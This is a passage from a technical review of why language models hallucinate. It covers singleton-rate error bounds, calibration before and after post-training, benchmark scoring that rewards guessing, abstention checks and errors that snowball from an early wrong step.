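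To apply the theorem to many facts, it helps to know how often a model will face a question whose answer was missing from its training data. Suppose users ask about 100 people equally often, and the data give the birthdays of 80 of them. A model that memorizes these 80 and guesses the other 20 at random, with every date equally likely, has an errᵢᵢᵥ of 10 per cent and a δ of zero. Its error rate is 19.9 per cent, just above the lower bound of 19.7 per cent. If it abstained on the other 20 instead, it would make no errors, but δ would rise to 0.2.

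Nobody has a list of the missing facts, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate how common they are. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. This estimate is the share of past observations that occurred exactly once.

For instance, suppose a sample of ten statements gives the birthdays of Ann (three times), Ben (twice), Cem (twice), Dee, Eli and Fay. Three of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement is about someone new is 30 per cent. This is because, if we remove one of the ten at random, there is a 30 per cent chance that the other nine don't mention that person, and the chance that the first ten don't mention the person in an eleventh statement is nearly the same. With a million statements, the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage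 points of the true figure at least 99 per cent of the time.

Kalai and colleagues adapt this method to questions and answers. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. An "I don't know" does not count as an answer. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the others. The source gives that answer with a fixed probability and otherwise abstains.

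For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the error rate then satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The number 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

The main step of the proof is to imagine that the missing answers are drawn at random after training. This changes nothing, because training did not depend on them. Suppose the classifier accepts 100 of the 365 possible dates for a person missing from the data. It has a 265/365 chance of rejecting the true date, and it accepts an average of 100/365 of the false ones. These two error rates add up to 1 however many dates it accepts, so it gets half of such items wrong on average. The reduction then uses this result to derive a minimum error rate for writing.

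Some calibrated models come close to this minimum. There is an efficient algorithm with δ = 0 whose error rate, again with a probability of at least 99 per cent, satisfies:

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√*N*

The model memorizes every answer in the data. On other questions, it abstains as often as the source does, and otherwise picks among the possible answers with equal probability. Kalai and colleagues repeat both bounds, with the same constants, in the supplement to their *Nature* article.

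These constants matter for smaller datasets. Suppose sr is 20 per cent, a question has 364 wrong answers and δ is zero. With a billion training examples, the lower and upper bounds are 18.9 and 20.0 per cent. With a million, they are 7.7 and 21.2 per cent. With 100,000, the lower bound is below zero, so it rules nothing out. The simpler claim, that a model will hallucinate at least about 20 per cent of the time if 20 per cent of facts appear once, is therefore established only for very large samples.

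That statement is also easy to misread, because the singleton rate, sr, is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. For example, 100 statements might mention 20 people once each and eight others ten times each. The singleton rate is then 20 per cent, although 20 of the 28 people, or 71 per cent, appear only once.

The theorem uses the number of singletons only to estimate how often users will ask about people who don't appear in the data at all. It also doesn't imply that a model will get the singletons themselves wrong, since the algorithm behind the upper bound memorizes them perfectly.

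The theorem's lower bound is near zero for spelling. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn from a sample to tell correct spellings from wrong ones, even for words in new combinations, and errᵢᵢᵥ is small. The capitals of countries follow no such pattern, but almost none of them are singletons, so the bound is low for them too.

Many facts appear just once, even in a collection as large as the web. Kalai and Vempala give the minutes of public meetings as an example of text full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats. Developers also remove duplicates from their data. In many kinds of data, the share of items that occur exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows. If half of all posts about who ate what for lunch appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

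### Experiments with repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experimental test of this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They used the 2024 version of the theory, which doesn't include prompts or abstentions. Its lower bound on the hallucination rate is roughly the monofact rate (the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data) minus the model's miscalibration. This version measures miscalibration at every level of probability instead of at one threshold.

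Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts were film records with six entries: an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated the records unevenly, following a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, and adjusted its shape to control the monofact rate. They trained each model on 10,000 records and used it to generate 10,000 more. A generated record counted as a hallucination if it was not in the full set of true records.

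As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, hallucination rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. Miscalibration also rose, so a slope of about one half is compatible with the bound.

The result supports the theory but doesn't isolate missing facts as the cause of the hallucinations. A bigram model can hallucinate by joining the start of one film's record to the end of another's if they share an entry, and Miao and Kearns found that models with a longer memory hallucinated less. Changing the shape of the Pareto distribution also changes how many different records the model has to learn.

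They then fine-tuned four transformers, two each from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on made-up biographies with seven details each, such as a birth date and an employer. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Lower rates again led to less hallucination and faster learning.

In one experiment, Miao and Kearns kept the monofact rate fixed at about 28 per cent and deliberately made the fit worse by repeating 5 per cent of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. Miscalibration in the smallest model, T5-Small, rose and stayed high, while its hallucination rate fell by about 40 per cent. When they prompted it for particular details, its accuracy stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition. With ordinary training, accuracy kept improving slowly, but the hallucination rate remained higher.

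The bound allows this trade-off. The repeated examples shift probability away from doubtful statements, which moves the model a little closer to one that only recites its training data. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model might bring up the repeated facts too often.

But repeating examples did not always reduce hallucination. In both GPT-2 models, repeating them early in training reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent, but repeating them late increased it. In the T5 models, early repetition had almost no effect on the final hallucination rate. A worse fit makes it possible for a model to make fewer errors, but whether it does depends on where it puts the probability, as with the overconfident birthday model.

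Miao and Kearns suggest that repeating only the monofacts would work better than repeating random examples, since the model is less sure of facts it has seen only once. This would be an effect of imperfect learning, because in the theorem a model can memorize a fact from one example. The paper later appeared in *PNAS*, reviewed by Kalai and Vempala.

### Output that is not in the training data

The bound subtracts miscalibration, so it leaves open whether a badly calibrated model could avoid hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in the 2024 framework such a model can do so only if it produces nothing new. They say a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they call the total probability of such statements its innovation rate.

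If the training data are all true, every hallucination is an innovation, meaning a statement missing from the data. The converse depends on the assumptions that there are at most *K* true statements in total and that every missing statement is equally likely to be true. Each of the |U| missing statements is then true with a probability of at most *K*/|U|, so any that a model might generate is false with a probability of at least 1 − *K*/|U|. This proof doesn't require the model to be calibrated.

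The same assumptions limit how much of the new output can be true. If *K*/|U| is one in 1,000, then with 95 per cent probability, at least 98 per cent of the model's innovation rate falls on false statements. The model can't avoid this by concentrating its probability on a few new statements, because it has no way to choose the true ones, or by spreading it widely, because nearly all new statements are false. More training data cannot remove the problem as long as the model produces new statements.

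Birthdays only loosely fit the assumption that all missing statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose there are 1,000 people and the data give the birthdays of 800. Every other date for these 800 people is false, while each date for the remaining 200 has a 1 in 365 chance of being true, about five times the average for all missing statements. Das and Srivastava show that their results still hold when the chances are uneven, but with weaker guarantees. Here, their general guarantee that a model which innovates also hallucinates holds with a probability of 98.6 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent under equal likelihood.

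In an experiment with made-up biographies like those Miao and Kearns used, the rates of innovation and hallucination were exactly equal. Das and Srivastava note that this was expected, because the details follow no pattern, so a new combination is almost certain to be false.

They also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and had a person and four language models judge the output. The share of new sentences closely tracked the share the judges rejected. However, the judges were asked only whether a text was a review, so the experiment did not measure whether the models' claims were true.

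The framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the data could produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. Even a correct sum counts as a hallucination if the source would never produce it. This definition matters a great deal for arithmetic or science but hardly at all for birthdays.

### Guesses that turn out to be true

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) mainly criticize the 2024 theory for implying that nearly everything new is false, which would mean a model can never discover anything. They trace this problem to the theory's assumption that all missing statements are equally likely to be true. In science, known results make some untested ideas much more plausible than others.

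Their revised theory adds a frontier of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. The ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on this frontier must lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). On average, a model will produce one hallucination for each discovery if every candidate has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and at least four if no candidate has more than a 20 per cent chance.

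A higher monofact rate suggests that more of the source is missing from the data, which leaves more room for both. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on data with monofact rates from 0 to 100 per cent. In one task, the models had to name a material from the elements it contains, its desired properties and a partial description of its crystal structure. The correct answers were added to a public database only after the training data were collected. In the other, they had to find the single change to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene activity.

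In both tasks, both models made more discoveries as the monofact rate rose. They still did when the researchers fixed the number of examples at 10,000 and the number of chemical systems (sets of elements) at 5,000, so a greater variety of systems cannot explain the increase. When the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as its training data, hallucinations rose along with discoveries.

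The fit to the data mattered here too. When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the same examples three or five times, its calibration error grew with the monofact rate, and the rise in discoveries disappeared. The study may undercount discoveries, because it marked a proposed material wrong if it was not the one on record, even if it met all the requirements.

This criticism affects the singleton theorem and the innovation result more than it affects the classification bound. The singleton theorem assumes that correct answers are random, so no model can do better than chance on the missing ones. The classification bound doesn't assume this, so if known chemistry helps a model recognize plausible materials, errᵢᵢᵥ falls, which lowers the minimum error rate.

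### Errors about facts that the model has seen

A model can also make confident errors for statistical reasons when its training data is missing no facts. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has seen every fact it will need, in perfect data, and may treat every other claim as false. With enough memory, it could answer every question correctly. They argue that this setting is fundamentally different from that of the earlier theories, whose calibration assumption forces a model to give probability to unseen facts.

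In this setting, the model receives a claim and scores how likely it is to be a known fact. If true facts are rare among plausible claims, a model that accepts every fact and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of other claims needs about 6.6 bits of memory per fact. Lowering that error rate to 0.1 per cent takes about 10 bits. Each further halving of the rate needs one more bit per fact, so removing the last few errors would require a lot of memory unless the model also rejects some facts.

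Guo and Li prove that when memory is limited and scores are evaluated by log loss, the best strategy is to give every fact and some false claims the same high confidence score, and all other false claims a score of zero. A stricter cutoff for answering would therefore not separate the high-scoring false claims from the facts. Guo and Li observed this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger language models fine-tuned on identification numbers, including the ISBNs of real books.

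Their result concerns the scoring of claims, so it applies to a chatbot's writing only to the extent that such scores determine what it writes. But it shows that a singleton rate of zero would not guarantee correct answers. Kalai and Vempala had suggested limited capacity as a possible cause of invented references to publications. A network may have far more parameters than there are articles to remember, but those parameters must also store everything else it has learned.

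## When training makes a model match its data, and when that stops

The lower bound on a model's error rate shrinks as δ grows, so it guarantees errors only in models that match their source closely by that measure. Pretraining tends to produce such models, and a short calculation with the log loss shows why. Post-training often undoes the match, which removes the guarantee. The model may then make fewer errors, or it may become more confident in its mistakes, depending largely on what developers reward.

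### Why log loss pushes δ towards zero

As before, δ is the gap between how often the model and the source write texts in *A*, the set of texts above the theorem's threshold. If the model writes them 80 per cent of the time and the source 70 per cent, δ is 0.1.

Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the probability of every text in *A* by a factor *s*, and then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. If *L* is the model's original average loss on text from the source, its new loss is

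*L*(*s*) = *L* − *p*(*A*) log *s* + log(*s* × *p̂*(*A*) + 1 − *p̂*(*A*))

The term with log *s* comes from the change to texts in *A*, which make up a share *p*(*A*) of the source's output. The last term comes from the rescaling, which affects every text. At *s* = 1, where nothing has changed, the slope of this curve is *p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*), and its absolute value is δ.

In the example the slope is +0.1, so making *s* slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. The best value of *s* is about 0.58, which brings the model's share of texts in *A* down to 70 per cent and lowers the loss by 0.028 per text. Whenever δ is not zero, some rescaling lowers the loss. So δ must be zero at a minimum of the loss, as long as the model's parameters allow such rescaling.

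The pressure is strong when a model is badly overconfident. For example, a model might put 90 per cent on a single date for each of many people whose birthdays are missing from the data. That date is right once in 365 times, so the best rescaling spreads the probability evenly over all dates, which lowers the loss from 8.2 to 5.9. But the reduction in loss is roughly proportional to δ², so the pressure fades as the fit improves. If the model in the first example wrote texts in *A* 71 per cent of the time, the best rescaling would lower the loss by only about 0.0002 per text.

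A model can reach a δ of zero without knowing anything, by spreading its probability evenly over all the dates. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician Philip Dawid, compare calibration to weather forecasting. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every morning is calibrated but not very useful. Dawid's standard applies to every level of probability, while δ measures calibration at only one threshold.

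### Which part depends on next-token training

This calculation applies to any program trained to maximize the likelihood of whole texts, whatever order it writes in, because nothing in the calculation refers to tokens. Next-token training is one example, since by the chain rule it maximizes the likelihood of whole texts.

The other requirement is that the model can learn the rescaling, which can depend on the order in which it writes. An autoregressive network has no single setting that makes a whole set of texts less likely. It has to change the probability of each token in turn, and the right change at each step depends on how the text is likely to continue.

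In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem for groups of answers with the same meaning. Suppose that on questions where a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 70 per cent, counting every phrasing, the answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Making all those phrasings less likely on such questions would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues' proof, which works on whole texts, shows that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

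They then show that to make the adjustment, an autoregressive model needs to estimate, at each token, how likely its text is to end in the answer it gives most often. With that estimate, a small extra computation can correct the next-token probabilities. Without it, the correction may be too hard to learn, and the misfit can remain after training. So the word-by-word design matters when a network cannot make this estimate.

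Applying this theorem to real models relies partly on conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn, but they prove only weaker versions of this. The loss here is measured on new text, not on the training examples. Language model developers watch that loss and stop training before it rises, while image classifier developers often keep training after it rises because they care about the share of correct labels. Some of their classifiers are severely overconfident as a result.

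### Calibration on meaning

The evidence used to come mainly from multiple-choice tests. Two histograms in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was right. Afterwards the match was worse. This result is now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is an old model and each answer in a multiple-choice test is a single token, which makes calibration on tokens the same as calibration on answers.

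When a question is open-ended, the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in the answer. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and its confidence in Paris is spread across all of these. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sampled 50 answers to each question from the model's own probabilities and grouped them by meaning. For mathematics, a program usually extracted the final number or formula. For other questions, a second language model reduced each reply to a short answer and judged which ones were equivalent, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA".

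The model's confidence is the share of the 50 answers that fall in the largest group. If the model is calibrated, the largest group should be right on 70 per cent of the questions where it contains 70 per cent of the answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 of these tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (primary-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after writing out their reasoning (chain of thought).

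Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident, and reasoning disturbed the calibration of base models too. The results for Qwen3-8B on OpenMathInstruct-2 are typical of the larger Qwen3 models. The error here is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect:

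| Form of answer | Error of base model | Error after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| Full sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 0.203 | 0.126 |

An error of 0.947 is close to the maximum, which means the model gave almost the same answer every time and was almost always wrong. The reply format may have contributed to the high error. Qwen models often started reasoning even when the prompt asked for one word, and Nakkiran and colleagues had to discard replies that were too long. The error of 0.507 for full sentences is still far above the base model's.

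Comparing three related 7-billion-parameter models helps to separate the effect of the training goal from that of the network. The first was the base model Mistral-7B. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which uses the ordinary log loss on examples of good replies. The third had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour whichever of two replies people or other models preferred. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the third was much worse. All three write one token at a time with the same kind of network, so neither token-by-token writing nor the kind of network can explain the difference.

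Reasoning breaks calibration for a different reason. The theory requires a model to have a good estimate of its answer before it starts working, and on a hard problem it doesn't have one. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted this well, the original model was well calibrated. The add-on predicted badly for all the models that reasoned first, and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

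A poorly calibrated model can still be accurate. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned about GSM8K problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100 per cent of their 50 answers to each problem.

The study measures only a model's confidence in its most frequent answer, and 50 samples are too few to measure very low confidence. If a model drew from 365 equally likely dates, some date would usually appear twice in 50 samples, so its confidence would be measured as 4 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect worse calibration on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

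### Why a finished assistant need not hallucinate

Because a base model is calibrated, its probabilities help predict what it will get wrong. Post-training can make the model use these probabilities to decide when to abstain, but the model then fits its data less well.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The theorem allows for this program because its δ is large, since people write many things that the program would never output.

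This kind of caution raises log loss sharply. Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data, and the source always gives a date when the question comes up. A model that says "I don't know" 99 per cent of the time and spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over the dates gives a wrong date about 1 per cent of the time. Its loss on the question is 10.5. A model that always guesses a date at random is wrong 99.7 per cent of the time, but its loss is only 5.9, so pretraining favours it.

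Adding examples of "I don't know" to the data doesn't remove the problem. The model learns how often its sources abstain on a given kind of question, but the model and its sources lack different facts. Someone who writes a person's birthday in an encyclopedia has no reason to express doubt about it, even if the model is never trained on that page.

"Poorly calibrated" is therefore ambiguous. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues write that models after alignment should not hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated. They mean poorly calibrated to the source, because a model that abstains no longer imitates it. The overconfident models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were also poorly calibrated, but that kind of miscalibration does not prevent errors.

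Calibration also differs from the accuracy of a model's stated confidence, which some tests report as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score on such a measure by answering every question wrong and stating 0 per cent confidence each time. A model that was always right but always stated 0 per cent confidence would get the worst possible score without ever hallucinating.

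### Errors and breadth

A model can also avoid errors by still saying new things, but only safe ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this possibility in 2024 and left open a question that Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) answered in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. In both papers, a program sees examples of valid texts and must produce new valid ones. It has a list of candidate "languages", or sets of valid texts, but doesn't know which one is the true language.

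Suppose every text is a whole number, and either all whole numbers are valid or all except one, which could be any of them. After a million valid examples, the smallest number that has not appeared is 58. The examples don't show whether 58 is the exception or just hasn't come up yet.

One strategy is to never write the smallest missing number. If there is an exception, every smaller number will eventually appear, so the exception will become the smallest missing number and the program will make no more errors. But if all numbers are valid, the program always leaves out a valid number. Writing that number would be an error if it were the exception.

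Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable list of languages, some algorithm eventually writes only new, valid texts. Their algorithm starts with a broad range of output that includes errors, and its output narrows as it learns to avoid them. Kalavasis and colleagues define breadth as the ability to produce every valid text that was not in the training data. They prove that for most lists, no program from a large class can eventually have breadth while avoiding errors. The class includes next-token predictors, but the difficulty in the example comes from seeing only valid numbers, not from the order in which the program writes digits.

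Under this theorem's strict standard, a program fails if it has any chance of writing an invalid text or if it leaves out a single valid one. The theorem therefore gives no error rate for a practical model, where omitting one number out of infinitely many would hardly matter.

Examples of invalid texts change the result. Until the program learns of an exception, it can assume there is none, and once it learns that 58 is invalid, it can write all the other numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both valid and invalid examples, programs can achieve breadth without errors for every countable list. They suggest that this is one reason feedback in post-training helps. A single correction helps much less with a birthday. Learning that someone was not born on 3 July leaves 364 dates, so it is more useful for the model to learn to abstain.

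### Tests that reward guessing

Developers choose between models partly by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. On these tests, a random guess at a birthday earns 0.003 points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

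A penalty for errors changes this. If a test deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*. With a penalty of 1, answering raises the expected score if the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75 per cent.

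For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination in four leading models of the time, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then checked whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows each result without the check and then with it. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the score with a penalty of 1.

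| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check removed about two thirds of three models' errors and a third of Claude's. It also lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scores included the penalty, the check improved all of them.

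The check works because a model that is unsure tends to give different answers. If it draws from 365 equally likely dates, two answers agree once in 365 times, so it almost always abstains. If it puts 90 per cent probability on one wrong date, the answers agree about 81 per cent of the time, so it usually gives that date. The large drop in errors therefore suggests that post-training had not erased these models' uncertainty, even if it had distorted it.

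Kalai and colleagues recommend that tests state their scoring rule in the prompt. Doing this let them use the model's two answers differently depending on the rule. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose slightly, from 71 to 73 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, for example. With a penalty of 1, the original check again raised all four models' scores. But all four remained overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without the check were below the zero they would have got by abstaining on every question.

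Stating the scoring rule had an even larger effect on GPT-5-mini. With the plain questions, it answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. When the prompt said that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, the same network, generating text in the same way, answered 21.8 per cent correctly and 76.7 per cent incorrectly.

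### Hallucination rates in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent firm that tests AI models, responded to the same problem with AA-Omniscience, a test whose main score penalizes wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. On difficult questions, all but three models in the launch results were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so older results may not be comparable.

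The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of abstaining on the questions it did not answer correctly. This differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other ten, its hallucination rate is 100 per cent, although only 10 per cent of its answers are wrong. A model that gets 20 right and 16 wrong, and abstains on 64, has a rate of 20 per cent but makes more errors.

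In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 per cent at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly. In late October, the firm had found rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

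Successive models from one company can differ just as much. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of the fall must therefore have come from more frequent abstention. A model with little knowledge can also have a low rate. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis published in September was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

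Some of the incentives have changed too. In the firm's overall index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination for 5 per cent. Under these weights, a model with an accuracy of 60 per cent and a hallucination rate of 50 per cent improves its expected score by guessing only if the guess is at least 77 per cent likely to be right.

The spread from 4 to 59 per cent is hard to explain if writing one word at a time determines how often a model makes things up. The companies do not publish their full designs, but if these models are autoregressive, as most language models are, something else must cause the differences. Training that encourages abstention is an obvious candidate, and instructions alone can have a larger effect. By the same measure, GPT-5-mini's rate on SimpleQA rose from 25 per cent with the plain questions to 98 per cent with an instruction to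 guess.

The rates cannot show how much the order of writing contributes, because none of these comparisons changes it. Word-by-word generation could make every model somewhat more likely to guess, and differences in post-training could hide this. The rates also cover different questions for each model, because each rate includes only the questions that model failed to answer correctly. The questions a more knowledgeable model fails to answer correctly are probably harder. A model with a low rate may also invent a date as readily as any other if a user insists on an answer.

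## Early words that commit the model to an error

The bad-prefix claim is strongest when a model could have answered correctly but wrote an early word that made a false continuation likely.

### Who chooses the early word

Suppose someone asks which Scottish philosopher wrote *A Treatise of Human Nature*. The model assigns a probability of 0.4 to David Hume, the right answer, and 0.3 each to Adam Smith and Adam Ferguson. The first word is therefore "Adam" with probability 0.6.

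If the user makes the model start its answer with "Adam", the answer is always wrong. This shows that a prefix can cause an error, but not how often the model would write that prefix on its own.

If the program draws each word according to the model's probabilities, it starts with "Adam" 60 per cent of the time and is therefore wrong that often. Drawing complete names would give the same error rate.

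Greedy decoding always starts with "Adam", so its answer is always wrong, even though Hume is the most probable complete answer. The order does matter here, because a program that wrote the surname first would pick Hume. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that taking the most probable word at each step does not maximize the probability of the whole text.

Greedy decoding often reduces errors, though. If the model assigned a probability of 0.7 to Hume, the right answer, greedy decoding would always choose it, while sampling would give a wrong answer 30 per cent of the time.

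Experiments with supplied text show that a small change to the prefix can have a large effect. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models definitions and asked for the matching words. Each model had 21 attempts per word, one greedy and 20 sampled. The models never produced 15 to 29 per cent of the English words, depending on the model, although they could pick most of these from four options.

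For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when given a definition of "unilateralism". When the prompt added that the word begins with *u*, the model answered "unilateralism" in all 20 new samples. It never did so with a wrong letter or no letter. Across the six models, the right first letter raised the success rate in English by 50 percentage points over a retry without a hint, and a wrong letter lowered it below the retry's rate.

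Greedy decoding cannot explain these failures, because the models also failed with sampling. After the original prompt, the models must have given the right word a low probability. The hint also adds information, since it rules out "isolationism". Xia and colleagues could not tell whether the hint helped the models retrieve a stored word or only narrowed their search.

The falsehood can also come from the user rather than the model. *MM-Snowball* (2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures. In the third turn of a conversation, the user asks about something that isn't in the picture, for instance why it is running. Later questions refer to the missing thing as "it", and the models tend to stay consistent with the conversation instead of the picture. A model can avoid this error by rejecting the premise.

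### Answering first and explaining afterwards

The best-known study of openings that models write themselves is from 2023. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was)
- whether a US senator from a given state had ever attended a given college (none had)
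- whether a list of 12 one-way flights connects two cities (it never did)

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time, and then gave reasons. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. On average, ChatGPT got 39.9 per cent of the questions right and GPT-4 got 16.6 per cent. These scores are a poor measure of ability because every question in a set had the same right answer, so a model that tended to give the other answer would do worse than chance.

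Zhang and colleagues then took the false claims out of the explanations and asked the same model about them in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognized 67 per cent of its mistakes and GPT-4 87 per cent. For instance, GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately it said he went to Bowdoin. Zhang and colleagues use the term hallucination snowballing for cases where a model makes further false claims to stay consistent with an earlier mistake.

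A tendency to say "no" could also explain the result for primes. A model with this tendency would deny that 9677 is prime and also, correctly, deny that 13 divides it. The tendency can't explain the results for the other two sets, where the wrong answer was "yes" and the correct reply to the follow-up question was "no".

Zhang and colleagues trace the first mistake to the limited computation a transformer does per token. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, this is too little to tell whether a large number is prime or to search a large network of flights, so the opening "Yes" or "No" is a guess. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10 per cent on the prime questions and 30 per cent on the flight questions.

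This is good evidence for the bad-prefix claim, since the same network often answered the same question correctly when it began differently. The error rates stayed about as high when Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, so greedy decoding was not the main problem, and the model's probabilities for the first word were themselves misleading.

### Recovering from a wrong start

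Many models newer than ChatGPT and GPT-4 reason before they answer. This removes the premature "Yes" or "No", but an early mistake in the reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. All of them sometimes corrected the error, including models that weren't advertised as able to do this. The errors still meaningfully lowered the accuracy of every model except DeepSeek-R1.

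*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) studied first steps that the models wrote themselves. It found that the first step strongly influences the final answer, and that reasoning models' ability to correct themselves appears overstated. A model may be less likely to detect its own mistakes than planted ones, because it would check them using the same probabilities that produced them.

Developers can train models to recover from early errors. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts a model partway through failed solutions and rewards it for reaching the right answer. To test recovery, the researchers cut a failed solution at every 10 per cent of its length, from 10 to 90 per cent, and had the model continue 32 times from each cut. The training made models better at recovering from misleading starts. So the harm from a bad prefix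 depends partly on how the model has learned to continue from it, even if the model always writes from left to right.

A model can also settle on an answer too early without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that take extra internal steps before answering multiple-choice questions. On 32 per cent of questions, one option led for at least three steps before the model switched to another. In 72 per cent of the switches, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Accuracy was 34 per cent higher on questions where the model switched, although only 52 per cent of the switches ended on the right answer.

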